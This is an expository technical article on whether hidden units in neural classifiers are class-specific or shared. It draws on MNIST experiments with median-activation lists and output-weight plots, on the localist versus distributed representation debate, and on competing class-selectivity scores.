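# Class-Specific and Shared Hidden Units in Neural Classifiers

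## What does it mean for a hidden unit to belong to one class?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing elements connected by numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels its training pictures correctly. The elements between the input and the output are called hidden units. No one assigns these units their roles, so training may produce a network in which some hidden units are used to recognise threes and others eights, or one in which the same units are used to recognise every digit. Measuring the network's accuracy is not enough to tell which of the two has happened.

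### A classifier with one hidden layer

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2018), in *Unbounded Output Networks for Classification*, used about the simplest network in which the question arises. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, followed by 2,000 hidden units and ten outputs. Hidden unit $k$ multiplies each pixel by an incoming weight, then adds up the products and a constant (the bias) to get a total $z_k$. An activation function turns this total into the unit's activation $a_k$, which it passes on.

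What it means for a unit to respond to a class depends on its activation function. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any total $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes $\max(0, z)$, which is zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise. The sigmoid-weighted linear unit, or SiLU, computes $z\,\sigma(z)$. It is close to the ReLU for large totals of either sign, but it is negative for negative totals, with a minimum of about −0.28 near $z = -1.28$. A ReLU can output exactly zero on every image of a class, while a sigmoid's output is always above zero, so we can only say that a sigmoid unit responds more to some classes than to others.

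Each hidden unit has one output weight per class. Write $v_{kj}$ for the weight from unit $k$ to class $j$, and $c_j$ for a bias. The class score is then

$$s_j = \sum_k v_{kj}\, a_k + c_j,$$

and the class with the highest score wins.

Training also needs a measure of error. Usually, the softmax function, $p_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$, converts the scores into probabilities, and the error for a single image is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_j$, where $j$ is the correct class. This error depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five to all ten scores leaves it unchanged. Squared error depends on the scores' absolute levels. It sets a target for each output, say 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and sums the squared differences between outputs and targets, so an overshoot adds as much error as an equal shortfall. Elfwing and colleagues trained one digit network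 with softmax and cross-entropy (the softmax network). They trained another with a form of squared error that set the target for the correct class to 2,000 and divided each squared difference by 2,000 (the large-target network).

The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The commonly used version of ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds.

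Networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are usually convolutional, meaning they slide each small filter across the whole image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and the whole map counts as one hidden unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an even broader definition, in which any single number that a network computes from its input can be a unit.

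### What a unit responds to, and what it does

A hidden unit can belong to a class because it responds to that class. For example, its activation might be high on images of threes and low on everything else. It can also belong to a class through its effect on the decision, if its output weights change the score for three but barely change the other nine scores. A class-specific unit responds to, or affects the score of, essentially one class, while a shared unit does so for several or all classes. A unit can be class-specific in one sense and shared in the other, so anyone using either label needs to specify the sense.

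Unit $k$ changes the gap between the scores for classes $i$ and $j$ by $a_k (v_{ki} - v_{kj})$, where $a_k$ is its activation and $v_{ki}$ is its output weight to class $i$. Its effect therefore depends on its output weights as well as on which inputs activate it. In a digit classifier, a unit that fires only on threes but has equal output weights to all ten classes is class-specific by response, yet it has no influence on which class scores highest. If its only large output weight is instead a negative one to eight, it still responds only to threes, and it lowers the score for eight when the input is a three. A unit that is active on threes, fives and eights but has a large weight only to eight is shared by response and class-specific by effect.

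Neuroscientists also found early on that a unit's responses can suggest the wrong function. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units came to respond to the same patterns as neurons in the visual cortex that most people considered edge or bar detectors. Someone who recorded only the responses would have guessed that the units detected edges or bars too. Lehky and Sejnowski therefore proposed also studying a neuron's "projective field", meaning its connections to later stages of processing. In a classifier with one hidden layer, a unit's projective field is its row of output weights.

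*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model feature (a unit or a direction in the space of activations) that responds mainly to sentences about business competition and promotes the idea of war in the model's output. Together, these show that the feature has to do with trade wars and bidding wars. To see how often what activates a feature differs from what it promotes, the researchers wrote some descriptions from the inputs that excite a feature and others from its effect on the output, then tested both kinds on several models. The input-based descriptions were better at predicting what would activate a feature. The output-based descriptions were usually better at identifying the text a model wrote when the researchers held the feature at a high value. The margins were often large, up to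 15 to 30 per cent. We should not expect gaps of the same size in a small classifier, because each hidden unit is one step from the scores, while a language model has many layers between most features and its output.

### Localist and distributed representation

Psychologists debated a version of this question long before image classifiers worked well. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished two kinds of representation. In a local representation, which later writers mostly call localist, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

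Hinton and colleagues base their case for distributed representations on what happens when a network learns something new. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" activates many of the same units, the network's predictions about gorillas change automatically. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the link from the units that all apes share, and only the units specific to chimpanzees stay linked to liking onions. In a network with one dedicated unit for chimpanzees, learning that chimpanzees like onions would not affect predictions about gorillas unless the designer added another process, such as letting activation spread between related units. Hinton and colleagues grant that dedicated units also have advantages, because a single unit is convenient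 to attach a name to and the person who builds the network can more easily know what each part represents.

The distinction between shared and class-specific hidden units matters because each kind might have a different benefit. Shared units might help a classifier apply what it learns about one class to other classes and to unfamiliar images, while class-specific units might be easier for a person to label and check. Both are conjectures that only experiments can settle.

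The extreme localist case is the grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to your grandmother. Jerome Lettvin introduced the name around 1969 in a comic story for students at MIT, and for years the idea served mainly as a target for criticism. Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, reserves the term for a unit that responds to one particular physical object. He calls a unit that responds to every member of a category, such as all hands or all cars, a "gnostic unit". Both count as local representations. In this terminology, a class-specific unit for the digit three is a gnostic unit, not a grandmother cell, because it should respond to threes in anyone's handwriting.

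Localists allow a unit that belongs to one class to respond weakly to others. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, describes a localist unit as one that responds most strongly to one familiar category and more weakly to things that resemble it, so a unit for the word DOG also responds a little to LOG and FOG. In a distributed representation, by contrast, each unit responds to several categories to the same degree, and only the whole pattern identifies the input. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, similarly argues that a cell for his great-aunt should respond quite well to a picture of his grandmother, because the two women looked alike, and hardly at all to a picture of a wrestler. On this view, a unit can belong to the class of threes even if it responds modestly to eights, though researchers also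 use a strict numerical test that allows no overlap between classes.

### Specific relative to what?

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) replied to an earlier defence of grandmother cells by Bowers. Their main point is that a representation is localist or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities.

A layer can be localist relative to one set of items and distributed relative to another. In a well-known three-layer model of reading, the bottom layer detects strokes, the middle layer has one unit for each letter in each position, and the top layer has one unit for each word. The word TIME activates four letter units, and each also responds to other words with that letter in that position. So the letter layer is localist relative to letters and distributed relative to words. Course slides from the University of Toronto compare "distributed" to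 "moving", which also means little until one says relative to what.

Plaut and McClelland also argue that a brain cannot hold a dedicated unit for each piece of toast, because one meets each piece only once and must recognise it from experience with other pieces. A single unit for toast in general would not capture differences in the bread, the browning and what is spread on it. A localist could add units for subvarieties, but wherever one stops, some distinction that matters in some context will be lost. Keeping a unit for every piece ever eaten, and letting them all contribute to recognising the next one, would give up the localist claim, they argue, because it spreads the knowledge over many units.

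In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers considers most of this an attack on a view that nobody holds. His theory needs single units only for familiar categories. For example, McClelland needs a unit for one particular tulip on the dining table only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip unit is enough, and he identifies a tulip when that unit's activity passes a threshold. Each tulip could still look different to him because of the particular set of units it activates across all levels of the visual system.

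This answers the objection that there are too few neurons for each class to have its own. It is less convincing for subvarieties, because the differences among tulips are now represented by a pattern across many units, which is close to what Plaut and McClelland had argued for.

Bowers also argues that separate units help when a network must keep several items active at once, because overlapping patterns can blend, and the blend may not show which items went into it. In simulations of short-term memory, he and his colleagues found that networks learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time and localist codes when they had to recall sequences. An ordinary digit classifier receives one digit per image, so this reason for separate units doesn't apply to it. However, Bowers notes that other researchers have found localist units in deep networks that also handle one item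 at a time, so blending cannot be the whole explanation.

A classifier's labels provide an obvious set of entities, which avoids much of this dispute. They also ease a problem in brain research. Plaut and McClelland point out that nobody can show that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. They cite one cell, out of 850, that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another; a 28th face might have excited it just as much. With MNIST, one can test every hidden unit on all ten classes. Whether a unit counts as class-specific still depends on how the classes are defined, though. A unit that responds to every breed of dog in ImageNet is shared among more than a hundred classes, but it would be class-specific if all those breeds were labeled "dog".

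### Sharing is different from confusion

In a network that must recognise zebras and tigers, a stripe detector is a shared unit because both classes use it, yet a single word describes what it detects. A unit that responded to zebras and teapots would also be shared, but with no evident reason for the pairing. Interpretability researchers call this second kind of unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Roy (2012) makes a similar distinction from the localist side in *A theory of the brain*. He argues that a letter unit is localist even though it responds to many words, because one can interpret its activity without looking at any other unit.

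Oikarinen and colleagues give an example of a shared unit with one meaning. Their imaginary "pets" neuron receives six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and fires on the first three. One can score a label by dividing the number of pictures where the label applies and the unit fires by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" scores a perfect 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. "Pet" describes the unit best, but a classifier of dogs and cats would not have that label. Judged only by the classifier's own labels, the unit would seem to be a dog unit that also fires on cats.

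Plaut and McClelland distinguish sparsity from perplexity. Sparsity is the fraction of units that a given thing activates. Perplexity is the degree to which the things that activate a given unit are unrelated. They call a unit with high perplexity "multiplex", which is close to what polysemantic means now. Sparse activity doesn't rule out high perplexity. For example, few cells in the rodent hippocampus are active at a time, but they can respond to quite different places in two very similar environments. Plaut and McClelland still expect units to respond mostly to similar things, because a unit adds up weighted inputs and similar inputs give similar totals. This tendency weakens in tasks such as recognising faces, where similar inputs need different answers and training must build larger weights to separate them.

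Counting the classes that excite a unit therefore cannot separate sharing from confusion, since the stripe detector and the zebra-and-teapot unit each respond to two classes. Telling them apart requires looking at the images, and even then an observer may miss a common property, such as striped glazes on the teapots. A unit that responds to only one class can also have more than one meaning. For example, a unit might respond only to images of cars, sometimes because of a wheel and sometimes because of a stretch of road, which would make it both class-specific and polysemantic.

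## How do median activations and output weights reveal class-specific units?

To identify class-specific hidden units in their digit classifiers, Elfwing and colleagues used median activations to find which digits each unit responds to, and output weights to find which digits' scores it affects.

### Building the top-ten lists

The experimenter runs the trained network on 100 randomly chosen training images of each digit, 1,000 in all, and records the activation of every hidden unit for each image. Let $m_{kj}$ be the median of hidden unit $k$'s 100 activations for class $j$. With 2,000 hidden units and ten digits, this gives a table of 20,000 medians. The ten units with the highest medians for a digit form that digit's top-ten list. Finally, the experimenter counts how many of the ten lists each unit is on.

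An invented example with four hidden units, three digits and lists of two shows how the counting works.

| Hidden unit | Median on threes | Median on fives | Median on eights | Number of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The list for three contains A and B, while the lists for five and eight both contain A and C. By this count, A is shared and B is class-specific. D is on no list, so we can't classify it this way. The same is true of most units, because there are 2,000 units and the lists have at most 100 places, which leaves at least 1,900 units on no list.

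Because the lists use the median, they pick out units that respond to most images of a digit and miss units that respond to one way of writing it. Suppose a hidden unit detects the short bar that some people draw through a seven, and 30 of the 100 sevens have one. The unit may be very active on those 30 images, but its median over all 100 will be close to zero, so it will not make the list for seven. Its mean would be higher, but a few images with extreme activations can also raise a mean without raising the median.

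A list also ranks hidden units against each other on one digit, without comparing each unit's responses to different digits. If a unit has a median activation of 5.0 on threes and 4.9 on eights, and the cutoffs for the two lists are 4.8 and 5.2, it will be only on the list for three, even though it responds almost equally to both digits. The lists depend on each unit's overall scale too, since a unit whose activations are all large can displace others.

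### The three networks

Elfwing and colleagues trained three networks for this analysis. Each had 2,000 SiLU hidden units and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. One was the softmax network. The other two, the large-target network and a version with a target of 1, used squared error, and they also applied the SiLU function to their class scores, so the output for class $j$ was $y_j = s_j\,\sigma(s_j)$. Training minimised

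$$J = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_n \sum_j \frac{1}{T}\left(T\,t_j^n - y_j^n\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $t_j^n$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the target for the correct class. Setting $T = 1$ gives ordinary squared error, and $T = 2{,}000$, the number of hidden units, gives the large-target version.

The researchers had proposed the SiLU in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for programs that learn by trial and error. They took the large target from their earlier classifier with unbounded outputs, for which they had chosen a target related to the size of the network.

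The size of $T$ matters most at the beginning of training, when all outputs are near zero. In the large-target network, the correct class contributes $2{,}000^2/2{,}000 = 2{,}000$ to the sum, while a wrong class with an output of 10 contributes $10^2/2{,}000 = 0.05$. With a target of 1, the correct class contributes 1 and the same wrong output contributes 100. So early training in the large-target network consists almost entirely of raising the correct output, and outputs for wrong classes can drift upwards without adding much error. The factor $1/T$ applies to every class, so for a given $T$, missing the target by 10 adds the same amount for any class. Elfwing and colleagues describe the objective as giving more weight to errors on the correct class, which is true of the early steps but not in general.

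A score far below zero also adds almost no error for a wrong class, because the SiLU turns it into an output very close to the target of zero. After training, the highest wrong score in the large-target network averaged about −1,200 on the training images, while the score for the correct class was almost always very close to 2,000. The exceptions were the 157 training images that this network got wrong, for which the correct class's score was also negative, with a mean of about −1,400. The SiLU is almost flat that far below zero, so small changes in the weights barely affect the output and the gradients are very small. This is probably why the network never learned those images.

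The error rates were as follows.

| Network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Large-target network ($T = 2{,}000$) | 0.26% | 1.27% |
| Squared error with $T = 1$ | 0.14% | 1.49% |
| Softmax network | 0% | 1.64% |

The network that made the most mistakes on the training images made the fewest on the test images, and the softmax network did the reverse.

### What was on the lists

Elfwing and colleagues compared the top-ten lists of the softmax network and the large-target network. In the softmax network, 14 hidden units were on two lists each and none was on more than two. Those 14 units filled 28 of the 100 places and 72 other units filled the rest, so more than four fifths of the listed units appeared for just one digit.

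In the large-target network, four hidden units appeared on more than seven lists, and two of these appeared on all ten. One of the two had the highest or second-highest median for every digit, and the other always ranked second or third. Together, the four units took up at least 36 of the 100 places. Elfwing and colleagues don't say how many units appeared on two to seven lists, so these four may account for only part of the sharing in that network.

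Some overlap would occur even if the lists had nothing to do with each other. Suppose each digit's list were a random choice of ten units out of 2,000. A given unit would then be on any one list with probability 0.005, and the expected number of units on two or more lists would be

$$2{,}000\left[1 - 0.995^{10} - 10 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{9}\right] \approx 2.2.$$

The softmax network's lists overlap less, but it still had 14 shared units, more than six times the number expected by chance. The probability of getting 14 or more by chance is below one in a million. Sharing in the large-target network is also clearly above chance. Random lists would put an average of 0.03 units on three or more lists, and would almost never put a unit on eight or more.

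However, this baseline assumes that every hidden unit is equally likely to be on a list, and some units are surely more active than others. Suppose that only 260 of the 2,000 units ever reach high medians and that each list is a random ten of those. About 14 units would then be on two or more lists, as in the softmax network. One or two would be on three or more, so finding none would not be surprising. The surplus over 2.2 might therefore reflect only uneven activity, rather than something that certain digits have in common. Checking which digits share units would help distinguish these explanations. If the shared units mostly joined digits that look alike, such as four and nine, uneven activity alone would be a poor explanation.

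The baseline also depends heavily on the length of the lists, and ten is an arbitrary choice. With random lists of 50, about 49 units would be on two or more. With lists of 200, the number would be about 530, and with lists of 2,000 every unit would be on all ten. A count of shared units therefore means little without the baseline for the same length. Reporting the count for several lengths would be better still, because a unit in the top ten for one class and eleventh for another looks class-specific at length ten but shared at length eleven.

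### Would the lists survive another draw, or an untrained network?

Elfwing and colleagues drew their 100 images per digit from about 6,000. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, the median of 100 of them has a standard error of about one eighth of their standard deviation. A new draw could easily move units close to tenth place on or off a list. The two units that were always in the top three are much less likely to drop off.

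In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden units whose activity predicts that the language model Gemma 3 4B will answer a question wrongly. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of 348,160 candidate units, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and kept the few units with nonzero weights. This method selected ten units for trivia questions and eight for biomedical questions, with four units on both lists. Two random lists of these sizes would share about 0.0002 units on average, so the overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

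They then repeated the selection on resampled versions of the same data and measured the overlap between lists as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average ranged from 0.45 to 0.69 across three sets of questions, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two lists can thus overlap far more than chance predicts even though many of their members depend on the particular sample. Part of the reason may be that 19 of the 22 selected units were closely correlated with unselected ones, so a near-duplicate could have taken their place. Ranking by median does not discard near-duplicates, so several copies of one detector could fill several places on a list. Measuring the stability of the MNIST lists would require resampling the images.

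An untrained network would be a more demanding comparison than random lists. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, made this comparison with a vision transformer, an image classifier that divides each picture into patches. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, such as fish and insects. For each group, they selected the hidden units with the highest activity relative to a baseline, about an eighth of all units on average, and measured how much the selections overlapped. They repeated this with one untrained copy of the network, which had random weights.

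The overall pattern of overlaps was similar in the two networks. Training mostly reduced the extreme overlaps, especially between groups that seem unrelated. It also increased the overlap between some related groups that had shared few units before, such as the dataset's two vehicle groups. Much of the sharing measured in a trained network may therefore have existed before training.

This could well be true of the digit networks too. Pixel values in MNIST are never negative, and nearly all digits have ink near the middle of the image. A hidden unit whose random incoming weights happen to be positive there will be active on every digit before any training. If an untrained network had such units on all ten lists, the two in the large-target network might be left over from initialization, and the softmax network's separate lists would be the result that needs explaining. Elfwing and colleagues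 report no lists for an untrained network, although they would be easy to produce.

Activation lists also gave mixed results in a much larger network with many hidden layers. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, ran nearly the same procedure on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights. They used exam questions in 14 subjects instead of digits, ranked the hidden units in each layer by mean activation at the end of the question, and listed 500 units per subject and layer. Related subjects shared more units, but even dissimilar subjects shared a substantial number. Units were largely shared in the early layers, more subject-specific in the middle layers, and less so again in the late layers. This trend can't appear in a network with a single hidden layer, so the MNIST result may not apply to every layer of a deep classifier.

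### Sorting the output weights

The lists show only what hidden units respond to. To examine how the units affect the output, Elfwing and colleagues assigned each one to the digit on which its median activation was highest. In the invented example, B goes to three, C to five, and both A and D to eight. The team then ranked the units in each group by that highest median, kept the top 50 from each, and plotted the output weights of these 500 units to all ten classes as a colour grid.

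If each group of units mainly supports its own digit, the large positive weights will lie in ten blocks along the diagonal of the grid, where each digit's units connect to that digit's output. The softmax network had this block-diagonal pattern, with more strongly positive weights inside the blocks and mostly smaller-magnitude weights outside them. In the large-target network, the weights were less concentrated in the blocks, and the classes shared more of the structure.

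In the extreme case, every weight outside the blocks would be zero. Writing $G_j$ for the group of units assigned to class $j$, the score would then be

$$s_j = \sum_{k \in G_j} v_{kj}\, a_k + c_j,$$

with only the class's own units in the sum. The network would amount to ten separate digit detectors that happen to have the same input. Elfwing and colleagues conclude that the softmax network had learned something close to this, with separate classifiers on non-overlapping subsets of the hidden units "to a large degree".

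The diagonal pattern is evidence that, in the softmax network, hidden units with class-specific responses also tend to have class-specific effects on the scores. The units are sorted using only their activations, so the blocks would not have appeared if the units that respond most to threes were no more likely to raise the score for three than any other score.

The plot has weaknesses that the lists do not. It assigns every unit to exactly one digit, even units that respond to all of them. Unit A in the example counts as an eight unit because its median on eights is 10, although its medians on threes and fives are 9 and 8. The two units on all ten lists of the large-target network take up at most two of the 500 rows, so a reader who saw only the plot could easily miss them. The plot also leaves out at least three quarters of the hidden units, the less active ones in each group, which may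 be less specialised. Finally, the comparison is made by eye. A number such as the share of the total absolute weight that falls inside the blocks would make it firmer. That share would be about one tenth if the groups were equal in size and the units' responses were unrelated to their effects.

Most hidden units in a deep network have no direct weights to the outputs, so researchers need another way to connect a unit's activation with its effect on the output. Pan and colleagues multiplied the activations of the top 100 units on their list for each subject by 1.5, and those of the next 400 by 1.2, in the 21 layers where this had helped on separate validation questions. Overall accuracy on new questions rose from 31.6 to 32.9 per cent. Chemistry gained 5.3 percentage points, but philosophy lost 5.0. These changes suggest that highly active units affect a model's answers, but that increasing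 their activations does not always help.

### Did sharing lower the error?

The large-target network had more shared units and a lower test error than the softmax network, but this comparison alone doesn't show that sharing reduced the error.

The difference in error is probably real. The large-target network misclassified 127 of the 10,000 test images and the softmax network 164, a gap of 37. If we treat the test images as a random sample, the standard error of this gap is at most about 17 images, and less if the two networks failed on some of the same images, as they very likely did. Test accuracy also varies between training runs, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues, from many identical training runs on CIFAR-10, that nearly all of this variation comes from the limited size of the test set and not from real differences in quality.

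Elfwing and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, which makes the gap of 22 images between the large-target network and the network with a target of 1 more convincing. They trained networks with 500, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units and six different targets, five times each. A target equal to the number of hidden units was the best or close to the best in every case. With 4,000 SiLU hidden units, raising the target from 1 to 4,000 reduced the average number of errors on held-out images from 149 to 118. With ReLU units, the average fell from 166 to 118.

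It is much harder to say what caused the improvement over the softmax network, because the two networks differ in error measure, output function and target. Squared error alone seems unlikely to account for much of it. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared squared error with cross-entropy on 28 tasks, averaging five runs for each. Squared error did as well or better on 22 tasks, but on MNIST the accuracies were comparable. Their networks were deeper than the ones here, so this is only indirect evidence about a single hidden layer.

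Elfwing and colleagues argue that a large target helps because a target of 1 is too small for training to separate the correct score from the others. With a target of 1, the correct score was typically about 1.25 and the highest wrong score about 0.14, and the two distributions overlapped considerably. They also measured separation as the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score, divided by the length of the vector of weights into the correct output. The smallest value for any correctly classified training image was 10.9 in the large-target network and 0.45 in the softmax network. Because of this wide separation, they also expected the large-target network to cope better with adversarial images, and it did. Their explanation does not mention shared units. A network could in principle achieve the same separation with class-specific units, so separation and sharing are competing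 explanations of the lower error.

A large target might also change how much the hidden units learn. Each term of the objective can be written as $T\,(t_j - y_j/T)^2$, which is 2,000 times the squared error for a network with a target of 1 and its output divided by 2,000. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that scaling down a network's output makes its hidden features change more during training, while scaling it up keeps them closer to their random starting point. The large-target network might have learned better features for this reason, whether or not several digits use them.

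The comparison of lists and weights also includes only one network of each kind. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their intermediate and later layers represented the images in substantially different ways. A second softmax network might therefore have five shared units or thirty. It probably would not have a unit on all ten lists, but no one can be sure without training it. MNIST is also an easy dataset. All three networks classified more than 98 per cent of the test images correctly, which leaves little room for one arrangement of hidden units to perform better than another.

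The network with a target of 1 could help show whether the large target causes classes to share hidden units, because it has the same error measure and output function as the large-target network. Elfwing and colleagues give no lists or weight plot for it, however. If several networks with a target of 1 also had hidden units on all ten lists, the large target could not be the cause of the sharing. The large-target network's lower error would then need a different explanation, because both kinds of network would have shared units.

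## Do the scores for a single unit's class selectivity agree?

A top-ten list ranks hidden units against each other for one class. Many researchers instead score each unit separately by how strongly its activations favour one class over the others. They use several such scores, which often disagree. The same unit can score close to the maximum of 1 on one of them and close to 0 on another.

### How each score works

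Every score uses the same data, the unit's activation on each image in a large labelled set. If the unit is a feature map, researchers usually average its activation over all positions.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from similar indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the unit's mean activation on the class where that mean is highest, and let $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ be its mean over the other classes. Then

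$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The index is 0 if the unit has the same mean activation on every class, and 1 if only one class activates it. It depends only on the ratio of the mean for the top class to the mean for the rest. An index of 0.5 means the top class has three times the mean of the rest, and 0.9 means nineteen times. Morcos and colleagues used the index to test whether removing class-specific units does more damage than removing others, and later researchers built it into the training objective.

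Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation tells us about the class, in bits. Let $Y$ be the class and $T$ the activation after sorting it into a few bins, such as "low" and "high". Then

$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y),$$

where $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$ is the entropy of $T$, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(T \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the class. Picking out one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits, and a unit with two bins can supply at most one of them. Unlike the index, mutual information has no favourite class, so a unit that separates five classes from the other five scores well. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with it.

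Precision looks only at the images that activate a unit most. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2015. They took the top 60 images for each unit, asked people what the images had in common, and called the unit an "object detector" if more than 75 per cent showed the same thing. One can replace the human raters with class labels, which gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{largest number of top-60 images from one class}}{60}.$$

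The remaining scores compare a class with all other classes. Strict localist selectivity is a yes-or-no test, which a unit passes if every image of one class activates it more than any image of another class does. Recall at perfect precision is a graded version of this test, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class does. A unit that passes the strict test therefore scores 1.

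Maximum informedness relaxes the test further by allowing errors on both sides of a threshold. For a given threshold, recall is the share of the class's images above it, and specificity is the share of all other images at or below it. The score is

$$\max\,(\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1),$$

where the maximum is over all classes and thresholds. A unit whose activation has nothing to do with the class scores about 0, and a unit that separates one class perfectly scores 1.

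The names of these scores vary between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for the share of highly activating images that belong to the class, which most other work discussed here calls precision. They use "precision" for the share of the class's images that highly activate the unit.

### Three units, three different winners

Suppose there are ten classes with 1,000 images each, and three hidden units. Unit 1's activation is 10 on a tenth of the images of class A and 0 on all other images. Unit 2's activation is 10 on every image of class A and 9 on all other images. Unit 3's activation is 10 on every image of five classes, including A, and 0 on every image of the other five.

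| Score | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Mutual information | 0.03 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Precision, top 60 images | 1 | 1 | about 0.25 |
| Strict localist selectivity | no | yes | no |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.10 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Highest class median | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Unit 1 has a mean activation of 1 on class A and 0 elsewhere, so its index is $(1-0)/(1+0) = 1$. The index would still be 1 if only one image in A activated the unit. An image that activates the unit certainly belongs to A, but only one image in a hundred does so. The entropy of the unit's activation is 0.081 bits, of which 0.047 remain once the class is known, so the unit provides an average of 0.034 bits of information about the class.

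Unit 2 has an index of $(10-9)/(10+9) \approx 0.05$, although a threshold of 9.5 separates class A without error. Unit 3's mean over the nine classes other than A is $40/9 \approx 4.4$, which gives an index of 0.38. A threshold of 5 catches all of A but also four of the nine other classes, so informedness is $1 + 5/9 - 1 \approx 0.56$. Unit 3's precision depends on how one breaks ties, because 5,000 images share the top activation. The most common class in a random sample of 60 of them would usually make up about a quarter of the sample.

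The index and maximum informedness rank the three units in opposite orders, and mutual information ranks Unit 3 first, so each unit comes first on at least one score. These disagreements have different causes, some of which are faults in the scores.

One fault of the index is that it depends on where zero is. Suppose we subtract 9 from every activation of Unit 2 and adjust the biases in the next layer to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, but the unit's index rises from 0.05 to 1. Its informedness doesn't change, and neither does its mutual information if the threshold moves with the activations. The index also stops making sense when activations can be negative, as with the SiLU units in the digit networks. In one experiment in *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used an activation function with negative values, and they subtracted each unit's minimum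 activation before computing the index. This keeps the index between 0 and 1, but it would also change Unit 2 from one of the least selective units in a network to one of the most selective.

The index also depends on the number of classes. If a unit responds equally to $k$ out of $C$ classes and not at all to the others, its index is

$$\frac{C-k}{C+k-2}.$$

With ten classes and $k = 5$, this gives Unit 3's index of 0.38. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 50 of them has an index of 0.91. An index above 0.9 therefore indicates a nearly class-specific unit in a digit classifier, but not in an ImageNet classifier.

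Mutual information depends on the choice of bins. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) used two bins in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, with the boundary at 0 for ReLU units and 0.5 for sigmoid units. With the boundary at 0, Unit 2 is always in the upper bin, so its mutual information is 0 bits instead of 0.47. They found that using more bins didn't significantly change their results, which suggests that units like Unit 2 were rare in their networks.

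Amjad and colleagues also proposed Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which measures how far the distribution of a unit's activations within each class departs from the distribution over all images, and takes the value for the class that departs most. The three units score about 0.2, 3.3 and 1 bits if the boundary for Unit 2 is at 9.5. Informedness ranks them in the same order, so part of the disagreement between mutual information and the other scores comes only from whether a score measures information about one class or about all of them.

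Most of these scores detect unusually high activations for a class, so they can miss a unit that identifies a class by being inactive. A unit with an activation of 10 on nine classes and 0 on class A has an index of 0.06 and an informedness of 0.11, but it provides the same 0.47 bits as Unit 2. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, found a unit of this kind in a network that classified pictures of clothing. Its informedness was 0.13, which rose to 1 when he also looked for classes with unusually low activations. Units this extreme were rare, and searching in both directions raised the average informedness in his networks by only about 0.02.

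### What the median catches and misses

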